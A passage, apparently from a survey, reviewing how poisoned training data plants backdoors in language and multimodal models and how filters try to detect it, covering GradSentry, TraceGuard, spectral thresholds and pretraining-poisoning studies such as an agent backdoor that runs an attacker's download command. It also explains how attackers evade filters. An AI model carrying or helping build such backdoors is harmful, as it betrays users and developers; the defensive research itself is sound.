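Because the poisoned sentences are hardly English, Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2 to rank the training data by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Of the 6,970 sentences, 50 were poisoned. On average over three trigger phrases, the 622 sentences with the highest perplexity contained only 18 of the 50. A random selection of that size would contain four or five, so perplexity did help, but 604 of the 622 sentences were clean. Film critics also write sentences that a language model predicts poorly, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

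The other ranking sorted training sentences by how close their hidden states in the poisoned classifier were to those of a misclassified test sentence containing the trigger phrase, with the closest first. This found more of the poison, but a defender still had to inspect 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data, to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. It also requires knowing the trigger phrase, so it can help clean up after someone has noticed an attack.

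Wallace and colleagues also found that the attack success rate rose more slowly during training than ordinary accuracy. Stopping training early therefore gives some protection, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop.

### Clustering hidden states and gradients

Later defences for text look for groups of poisoned examples. CUBE (Cui et al., 2022) trains a small encoder on the suspect data and clusters its hidden states with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. Unlike the 2-means step in activation clustering, HDBSCAN does not force the data into two groups. GraCeFul (Wu et al., 2025) clusters the examples' gradients rather than their hidden states.

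Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, ran both methods on poisoned question-answering data for a language model. In each dataset, 10% of the examples were poisoned. CUBE caught at least 98% of them in every test, but its F1 score was only between 31% and 71%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

We can calculate from these figures that CUBE removed between 9% and 48% of the clean examples. GraCeFul removed none in the same tests. On one dataset, GraCeFul missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, but the attack no longer worked after training on the remaining data.

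GraCeFul did much worse on a version of that dataset without any poison, where it removed 48% of the examples. A clustering method may divide varied clean data into groups and then treat one of them as poison.

### Scoring each gradient on its own

Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, does not compare examples with one another. It looks at how many directions a single example's gradient spreads over:

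1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the output layer, which turns the model's last hidden vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This gradient is a large matrix.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆, which measure the matrix's strength along separate directions.
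4. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p₁₆.
5. Compute the spectral entropy, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The entropy H is 0 if one direction has all the strength, 0.5 if four directions share it equally, and 1 if 16 directions do. GradSentry removes examples with high entropy.

GradSentry draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If the curve does not have two clear peaks, the cut-off is 0.7.

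Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on four datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples. They tried four kinds of trigger: rare character strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, different trigger words in different parts of the prompt, and prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible. Each backdoor made the model add an invitation to click on a malicious link. The table gives the range over the four triggers, with the clean losses calculated from the F1 scores.

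| dataset | poisoned examples caught | clean examples removed | attack success, no defence | attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | all 340 | 8.0% to 9.6% | 50% to 99% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | all 500 | 0.02% to 0.04% | 94% to 99.5% | 0% |
| CoQA | all 500 | 0.07% to 0.09% | 95% to 99% | 0% |
| NQ | all 500 | 0.5% to 0.6% | 96% to 99% | 0% |

The model's accuracy on ordinary questions was at most 1.7 percentage points below the undefended model's. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry removed 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

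GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%. A spectral filter cannot work when most of the data is poisoned, but GradSentry scores each example independently and uses the other examples only to set the cut-off.

The choice of layer greatly affected the results. Zhao and colleagues also computed the entropy from the gradients of LoRA adapters, the small sets of added parameters that many developers train instead of the whole model. With the best adapter and the automatic cut-off, the filter caught 99.6% of the poison but would have removed about two thirds of the clean data.

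### Does the entropy detect a backdoor or a long answer?

According to Zhao and colleagues, the entropy is high because a poisoned example trains the model both to keep answering the question and to connect the trigger with the link, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. For an answer of T tokens, the gradient of the output layer is

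(p₁ − e₁)h₁ᵀ + (p₂ − e₂)h₂ᵀ + … + (p_T − e_T)h_Tᵀ,

where p_t now stands for the model's predicted probabilities for token t, e_t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and h_t is the hidden vector. Each token adds a matrix with only one direction, so a gradient from T tokens has at most T singular values above zero. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of eight tokens can't score above log 8 / log 16, or 0.75.

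In tests on FreebaseQA and CoQA, the cut-offs that would have best separated clean and poisoned answers were between 0.755 and 0.759. Short factual answers may pass only because they are short, while the added text and link make every poisoned answer longer. An attack that replaces one short answer with another might not raise the entropy at all. All four attacks add the same link, so these tests can't show whether length explains the results.

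Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompt and put half or 70% of the correct answer before the link. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the examples still contained the link. They left testing an attacker who chooses the poisoned text specifically to lower its entropy for later work.

### Poison that reads like ordinary data

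Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a very different kind of poison. Their attacker contributes examples to a fine-tuning set to get the finished model to reveal questions other people contributed. Each poisoned prompt asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices in linear algebra, and the answer is a question on that topic. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data.

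With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The poisoned examples contain no strange phrases, malicious links or wrong answers.

Furukawa and Oprea tried to find the poisoned examples with three text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a few vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a network on artificial tasks about the text, and SIK converts embeddings into a sparse form before looking for isolated points. They applied each detector to the prompts, the answers, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2%, which is the true poisoned share. They also asked a language model whether each example was suitable for training. The table shows recall.

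| method | prompts | answers | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 39% | 14% |
| DATE | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| language-model judge | – | – | 4% |

Five of the ten configurations caught no poisoned examples. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would catch about 2% of the poison, so SIK did no better than chance. The judge also did no better than chance, since its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged about 4.6% of the data.

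DATE's 40% recall is less impressive than it looks because it means finding only about two of about five different poisoned prompts. DATE flagged roughly 100 prompts with a precision of 2%, so about two of them were poisoned. There were so few poisoned prompts to find because the attacker had used the same ones many times, and Furukawa and Oprea had removed duplicates before running the detectors.

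Removing duplicates may have discarded the best evidence of the attack, which was that 20 of the 5,140 examples contained the same request for a question about matrices. One such request is unremarkable, and the detectors looked for texts that were individually unusual, as did the distance filters that failed in the 1,000-dimensional example. A filter that counted repeated prompts might have found this attack easily, although an attacker could respond by rewording the prompts.

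CVDD probably did best on the answers because the poisoned ones are questions and the rest are worked solutions, but even there it missed most of the poison.

In the GradSentry experiments, every poisoned answer contained the same out-of-place link. Furukawa and Oprea's poison is normal mathematical text, and the pairing of a request with a question makes it harmful. They did not test a gradient filter. GradSentry's entropy might not help, because the benign answers in this dataset are solutions with many tokens of their own. The difference in poisoned share, 10% compared with 2%, seems less important, since GradSentry also found all the links when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

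### Removing a few tokens instead of the whole example

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, score spans instead of examples. They developed the method mainly to stop models from learning private information, but they also tested it on poisoned code. A reference model that has not seen the suspect data computes, for each span w,

L(w) = average of −log(probability of the token, given the tokens before it).

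If L(w) reaches the cut-off, the defender masks the span, either by deleting it or by keeping it in the text but leaving it out of the training loss. In the second case, the model still uses the span as context but is not trained to predict it.

Leaving spans out of the loss makes false positives less harmful, because the model still learns from the rest of the example. In one test, ten invented programmers each had a harmless habit, such as ending lines of Python with semicolons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced the habit in 24% of the tasks. Surprise Masking reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1% that remained when Tyagi and colleagues masked exactly the right tokens. This suggests that masking could also stop a model from learning a backdoor's payload, provided the reference model assigns the payload a low probability.

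The test on poison used dead code, which doesn't affect what a program does but can serve as an attacker's trigger. DePA (Tsai et al., 2025) finds dead code by removing lines one at a time and comparing the perplexity of the code that remains. Surprise Masking is simpler because it scores each line directly.

Tyagi and colleagues chose a cut-off on one set of 974 short programs and applied it to a second set, in which 32 of 656 programs contained poison. The average F1 was 0.64, which implies a recall of at least 47%. DePA's published F1 was 0.24, but the comparison is not exact because the original poisoned programs were unavailable and Tyagi and colleagues had to recreate them from the published description.

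Dead code is conspicuous to a language model, and other unwanted training data is much less so. Tyagi and colleagues measured how often a harmful text was more surprising than a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%:

| unwanted text | harmful text more surprising |
|---|---|
| lines of dead code | 99% |
| risky medical advice | 89% |
| insecure code | 66% |
| invented citations | 50% |

Programmers usually write insecure code in familiar ways. An attacker who wants to make a coding model write insecure code can therefore poison its training data with examples that a likelihood filter would probably not remove.

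### How much to remove when ε is unknown

Many of these tests gave the defender information that a real one would lack. Furukawa and Oprea set their detectors to flag the true share of poison, and spectral signatures also depend on an estimate of that share. GradSentry doesn't need this estimate when it can find a gap between two peaks. Otherwise it uses a fallback cut-off of 0.7, which doesn't suit every model. In tests on six other language models, the best cut-off ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80.

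*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of data it removes according to how closely several rankings agree. It embeds pairs of images and text with the existing encoders of a CLIP model, then calculates six features for each pair. Some measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, and the others detect phrases that recur in the dataset or that make a text a poor fit for its image's neighbours.

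TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. This count averages 0.5 over the dataset, because each of the five rankings contributes 10%. The method then selects one ranking and considers removing its top fraction p, for several values of p. It chooses the p that maximises

p × (c − 2),

where c is the average count inside the removed set minus the average outside it, and must be at least 1.

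Suppose 5% of the pairs are poisoned and come first in the selected ranking, with an average count of 4, while the next 5% are clean and have an average count of 1. The candidates compare as follows:

| fraction removed | average count inside | c | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 3.57 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 4 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.22 | 0.022 |

TraceGuard would remove 5%. It first checks whether many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. If so, it can instead select every pair that contains the phrase, which may catch poison further down the ranking. If the poison has no common phrase, TraceGuard looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking.

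Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack set-ups, using the same settings throughout. On average, it caught 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean pairs, though it removed as many as 16% of the clean pairs in one set-up. When models were trained on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups, though one of those 13 attacks had hardly worked even before filtering.

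Catching most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

Adjusting how much data to remove helped when there was a lot of poison. With 20% poison in the BadCLIP++ attack, removing a fixed 5% of the data left the attack with a 98% success rate, while TraceGuard reduced it to 4%. But TraceGuard missed the poison at all four shares tested between zero and 5%, and adjusting the amount can't help if the ranking puts the wrong examples at the top.

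TraceGuard also removes data when there is no poison. Li and colleagues found that it discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean dataset from mixed sources. This is partly because TraceGuard starts from the smallest fraction on its list, instead of removing nothing, when no fraction meets the condition on c.

In one text-based backdoor attack, using two alternative phrasings lowered the recall of outlier removal from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16%. In another attack, changing both the images and the wording lowered recall to 1%, but it also lowered the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%.

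A defender with a trusted clean sample can set the cut-off more directly. If the sample contains 2,000 examples, a cut-off at the twentieth-highest score will remove about 1% of similar clean data, whatever ε is. This controls how much clean data is lost but doesn't measure recall. To estimate recall, the defender also needs examples of poison. The defender can plant some, but the estimate then applies only to attacks like the planted ones.

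The sample also has to resemble the data that the defender will filter. In one of Tyagi and colleagues' tests on private information, a forbidden passage scored higher than a permitted one 74% of the time on the validation data but only 53% of the time on the data they wanted to clean. Even a score that ranks texts well may have no good cut-off when the targets are rare. When the researchers looked for passwords and other credentials in code, a credential character scored higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time, but the F1 was only 0.47 because every cut-off masked too much ordinary code.

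The table below compares the studies. Several of the clean-data losses are calculated from the published precision, recall or F1. Those for Wallace and colleagues are calculated assuming the defender deletes every sentence up to the stated point in the ranking.

| study and method | representation | poisoned share | recall | clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, perplexity | likelihood under GPT-2 | 0.7% | 36% | 9% |
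| Wallace and colleagues, distance to known trigger sentences | classifier's hidden states | 0.7% | 84% | 22% |
| CUBE, run by Zhao and colleagues | encoder's hidden states | 10% | 98% to 100% | 9% to 48% |
| GraCeFul, run by Zhao and colleagues | gradients, clustered | 10% | 89% to 100% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GradSentry | gradients, scored singly | 10% | 100% | 0.02% to 9.6% |
| Furukawa and Oprea, CVDD on answers | learned text vectors | 2% | 39% | 1.3% |
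| Furukawa and Oprea, language-model judge | the text itself | 2% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Tyagi and colleagues, dead code | likelihood of each line | 5% of programs | at least 47% | – |
| Li and colleagues, TraceGuard (images with text) | separate encoders | varies by attack | 90% to 100% | 0% to 16% |

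## Can a filter find a few hundred documents among a billion?

In most of the experiments on text filters, poison made up between 0.7% and 10% of the data. An attacker who targets pretraining can usually supply only a much smaller share. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.000025%. Such a small share would hardly matter if an attack needed a fixed percentage of the data, as earlier research on pretraining attacks assumed.

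### The number of documents matters more than their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering every size, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones trained on much more clean text. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

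Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

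They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough each time to push the attack success rate past 80%. One plausible reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more does little to counteract the poisoned ones. This would fit Manoj and Blum's theoretical result that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data.

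The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make models comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to install a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Clean data can help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, it kept the backdoor from activating without the trigger, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data strengthened the poison's effect.

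Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In one test, they gave a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 examples of German questions with English answers, and the language-switching backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and six co-authors tested a more harmful backdoor through a complete training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, first on example conversations, then on human preferences, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

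The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that presented the link between trigger and command as fact. Fake conversations in which an assistant issued the command worked far less well. The two triggers were a rare string of Unicode characters and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company.

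The headline success rate for the largest model is 92.7%, but a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. The table also gives the average rate per attempt. All figures are means of three training runs.

| trigger | parameters | at least one success in 32 attempts | success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
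| file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the first measure is appropriate because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. This measure can't be calculated from the average success rate per attempt. If every prompt and every training run were equally vulnerable, a 10.9% chance per attempt would give at least one success for 97.5% of prompts, but the observed share was 51.9%. Much of the difference came from variation between training runs, with the share for this model ranging from 24% to 84%.

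The team also reports an effect when only 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned. This result comes from one run of the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger rather than the file path that produced the 92.7% result. The command appeared at least once for 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of all attempts. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect was probably real, but it was small. In a run with 50,000 poisoned documents, the command appeared for only 0.8% of prompts, which the team attributes to chance variation between runs. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs.

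### Are larger models easier to poison?

Neither study found that larger models are safer. Souly and colleagues gave the larger models more clean text and kept the number of poisoned documents the same, and the attack worked about equally well at every size. Hu and colleagues kept both the clean text and the poison the same, and the attack worked better on larger models. The results are compatible if larger models learn more from each poisoned document and the additional clean text offsets this effect.

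A few of the team's runs combined the two designs by giving each model a corpus proportional to its size. With 50,000 documents containing the rare string, the share of prompts with at least one success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough. Neither study trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

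### The smallest group that a spectral filter can detect

Neither study tested a spectral filter, but we can calculate how many poisoned points there must be for one to detect them. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, proves for complex-valued Gaussian data that extra variance in one direction affects the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix only above a threshold. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, by Baik and Silverstein, extends the result to real-valued and non-Gaussian data. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) gives the threshold as σ²√(d/n), where σ² is the variance in every other direction.

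In the 1,000-dimensional example, σ² is 1. If k poisoned points lie together at the typical distance √d, they add kd/n to the variance in their direction. They affect the top eigenvalue if

kd/n > √(d/n), which means k > √(n/d).

With 1,000 dimensions, this gives the following figures:

| training points | top eigenvalue of clean data | smallest detectable group | share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
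| 100,000 | 1.21 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1.02 | 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 1.002 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |

Ten points among 100,000 raise the variance in their own direction only to 1.1, less than 1.21. They are still at the limit of detection because the top eigenvector can combine that direction with others in which the clean points happen to vary more than average.

The transition is abrupt. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) explains that below the threshold, the top eigenvalue behaves exactly as it would without any poison, so this test cannot detect 250 poisoned documents among a billion. With 2,000 poisoned documents, the top eigenvector would point largely toward the poison. Each poisoned point would score about 750 along it, while the highest score among the billion clean points would be about 37.

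When the number of poisoned documents is fixed, they become harder to detect as the corpus grows. The threshold √(d/n) falls as n grows, but the poison's extra variance falls faster, in proportion to 1/n. A group of 250 poisoned documents is detectable in a corpus of up to 62.5 million documents and undetectable in a larger one.

These figures assume that clean data has the same variance in every direction. If one direction has variance 50, as in the anisotropic version of the example, poison in another direction must exceed that variance to determine the top eigenvector. In a corpus of a billion documents, this would take about 49 million poisoned ones. Whitening could bring the number back to about 1,000, but the defender would need to know the clean variance in every direction to within about 0.1%. Groups of similar clean documents would also cross this threshold, and a billion web pages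 contain many groups of more than 1,000.

The theorems about robust means don't help at this scale. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the guarantee for data with bounded variance requires about d/ε points, or four billion, and the stronger sub-Gaussian guarantee requires d/ε², or 16 million billion. Even with that much data, the guarantees only concern the mean, and the 250 documents would shift it by at most 0.000008, far less than the sampling error of 0.001.

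### Looking for documents that resemble each other

The threshold applies only to detection using the top eigenvalue. If the 250 poisoned documents have identical vectors, a defender can find them by searching for unusually close pairs. In the round cloud of the example, two clean points typically have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero. A billion points form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and the most similar clean pair would have a similarity of only about 0.28. A cut-off of 0.3 would flag almost no clean pairs, but it would flag most poisoned pairs if a shared direction accounted for more than 30% of the poisoned points' squared distance from the mean.

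Comparing every pair of vectors would take too long, but approximate search methods can first group likely neighbours and then make only a small fraction of the comparisons. A greater difficulty is that real documents resemble each other far more than points in a round cloud do. The web is full of copied articles, licence texts and pages made from the same template, so near-duplicate search would return a huge number of harmless groups. Removing all but one copy from each group would lose little information and would defeat an attacker who simply repeats one document 250 times.

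The attacker can avoid this by writing documents that differ from one another. Hu and colleagues generated theirs from 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each domain and 50 styles. An embedding that mainly represents topic and style would place these documents far apart. The team argues that such documents leave little signal for filters based on anomalies or known signatures.

However, the poisoned documents all repeat the same web address, because the model has to learn a fixed command. A defender could search for rare strings that occur in many otherwise unrelated documents, without using embeddings. Legitimate installation instructions also repeat addresses, so somebody would have to check which addresses are safe. Li and colleagues, whose TraceGuard filter looks for shared phrases in image captions, caution that a shared pattern is not necessarily malicious.

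Local density scores flag isolated points rather than points that lie close together. Huang and colleagues computed them within random batches of 2,048 pairs because using the whole dataset could require too much computation. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, only about one batch in 2,000 would contain any. A poisoned document in a sparse region would therefore get a high score within its batch. In a search of the whole corpus, its nearest neighbours could all be poisoned too, which would lower its score.

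Embeddings from a small model trained on the corpus would help only if that model learned the backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even the 600-million-parameter model learned it. The method looks less promising for the agent backdoor, because the smallest model that Hu and colleagues trained issued the malicious command in fewer than 1% of attempts. The small model would also have to train on the entire corpus, since a random twentieth would contain only 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents.

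### Filtering one part of the corpus at a time

Splitting the corpus by website, date or topic can make a small group of poisoned documents easier to detect. If all 250 come from a section with one million documents, they make up 0.025% of that section instead of 0.000025% of the corpus. A spectral filter in 1,000 dimensions would need only 32 of them to detect the group.

As with filtering each cluster separately, splitting makes detection harder if the attacker spreads the poison evenly. For a billion documents in equal sections, the calculation gives:

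| number of sections | documents in each | poison needed for detection, all in one section | poison needed for detection, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 62.5 million | 250 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 10 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 32 | 32,000 |

The defender should therefore split the corpus by a property that the attacker can't easily vary. An attacker who controls one website can put poison only there, so splitting by source would expose it. But public comment sections let an attacker place text on many websites, which makes the source less informative. Whether splitting by topic works depends on how varied the poison is. The 500,000 documents in the main experiments by Hu and colleagues cover 10,000 topics, or 50 documents per topic, but they are all about computing infrastructure. They would stay together in one broad section for technical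 text but be separated if the corpus were split into thousands of narrow sections.

Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in training, which doesn't require detecting any poison. This reduces the model's exposure to poison from the sources that are easiest to attack, but it also reduces training on any clean text that only those sources provide.

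### Filtering data as a stream

A billion vectors with 1,000 entries each take up about four terabytes at four bytes per entry, too much for the main memory of most computers. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter that reads the data once, one point at a time. Earlier efficient methods whose errors do not grow with the dimension d stored the entire dataset and needed memory of at least order d². The streaming filter needs memory only in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors.

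A filter works in rounds, and each round depends on which points the earlier rounds removed. Storing a list of the surviving points would take too much memory, but the defender can store the removal rules instead, such as a direction and a cut-off, and apply them to each point as it arrives. An ordinary spectral filter may need about d rounds, so its rules could still take memory of order d². Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use a filter whose number of rounds grows only as a power of the logarithm of d/ε.

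With a single pass, the defender also can't go back to compute the covariance of the points that survived the first round. Instead, the algorithm uses new points from the stream for each round, after applying all the existing rules to them. This works because the new points come from the same contaminated distribution as the old ones, so the proof assumes that the attacker chooses a distribution and the points are drawn from it independently. A web crawl that reads one website after another may not satisfy this assumption, but shuffling the documents first would help.

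For clean data with bounded variance, the theorem requires about d²/ε points for a single pass, compared with d/ε for a filter that can reread its data. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the single pass requires about four trillion points. A developer whose corpus is on disk can read it several times, so the multi-pass version is probably more useful. Both versions make a filter easier to run on a huge corpus, but they don't reduce the number of poisoned documents needed for detection.

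### Recall and false positives in a billion documents

A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% deletes a million clean documents from a corpus of a billion. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 of the deleted documents is poisoned. A developer may accept this loss, since 99.9% of the clean data remains, unless the filter mainly deletes rare material.

Checking a million deleted documents by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. An automatic second stage is more realistic. Zhao and colleagues' gradient method took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on short questions and answers. At that speed, one machine would need 8 to 19 months to score a billion documents, but 6 to 14 hours to score a million selected by a faster filter. Longer documents would take more time, and the second stage can't catch poison that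 the first one missed.

The recall a defender needs depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker supplies. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their attack. To leave only 100, a filter needs a recall of 60% if the attacker supplies 250 documents and 96% if the attacker supplies 2,500. For the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, it would need 99.98%, which is consistent with their view that filters need nearly perfect recall. A limit of 100 may be too strict for that attack, since 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs. Leaving 250 out of 2,500 requires a recall of 90%.

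Some attacks should be easy to filter to this standard. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contain hundreds of random tokens in a row, so a perplexity filter would probably catch far more than 60% of them. Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to filter. The best detector that Furukawa and Oprea tested caught 39% of the poison and removed about 1.3% of the clean examples. At those rates, it would miss about 153 of 250 poisoned documents and delete about 13 million of a billion clean ones. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so nobody knows whether 153 would be enough for their attack.

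An attacker who expects a filter can also supply more poison. To get 250 documents past the filter, they would need to submit about 625 if its recall is 60%, 6,250 if it is 96%, and 25,000 if it is 99%. Submitting more takes more work and may also make the poison easier to detect. In the 1,000-dimensional example, 6,250 similar documents would be well above the threshold of 1,000 for a spectral filter.

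## Are there poisons that no outlier test can find?

All the filters described so far rely on some difference between poisoned and clean points, such as a shared direction, a sparse neighbourhood or an improbable sentence. An attacker who knows which difference a filter uses can try to make poisoned points that lack it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue more generally that every defence needs assumptions about the clean data or the attack, because without them a defender cannot tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

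### Cats in hats

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat therefore works as a trigger, but a similar dataset could come from photographers who put hats on their cats. If the files were identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the files would have to treat them the same way, so it would either remove genuine data in one case or leave poison in the other. The earlier example with 1% of the points at 10 posed the same problem, since those points could be a rare genuine group or an attacker's additions.

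Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

The argument rules out a filter that works on every dataset against every attack. It doesn't make any particular attack undetectable, because a defender often knows something about the clean data or the attacker's methods. Each kind of filter depends on a different piece of such knowledge:

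| what the filter looks for | what it assumes | when that is reasonable | what breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| excess variance in the embeddings | clean variance is limited and known | a trusted clean sample exists | genuine clusters, such as texts in a rare language |
| separation in the hidden layers | the network represents the trigger strongly | many poisoned examples share one trigger | attacks designed to reduce the separation |
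| a trigger of limited size | the attacker makes small changes | small patches on images | a hat |
| examples that do not improve accuracy on clean data | poison and clean data teach different things | the poison has wrong labels | correctly labelled poison |
| improbable text | poison reads oddly | random tokens, dead code | insecure code in a familiar style |

Defences that take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data also assume that the features important for accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most real datasets, where many useful features are rare.

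### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The output here measures how clearly the model prefers the given label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example,

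s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A backdoor should fail when the training set contains no poison (k = 0) and work when all the poison is present, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and measured how much each training example helps the model classify every other example. Poisoned examples help one another a great deal, so the filter searches for groups whose members help one another the most in total. It then deletes the 10% of examples that appear most often in such groups.

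They tested eight attacks with between 1.5% and 10% poison. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images in all eight. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images stayed at 31% or lower in three of the attacks, and SPECTRE did worse than spectral signatures in all six attacks they tried it on. Their filtering lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival defence, which assumes that poison does not help with clean data, did slightly better on six attacks but worse on two with correctly labelled poison.

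The new assumption can also fail. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the training data, half of the poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding another had no effect and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but a defender would have to know the problem existed. The filter would also delete the strongest feature of a clean dataset. Training 100,000 networks is feasible only when they are very small.

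### Poison that nobody can read

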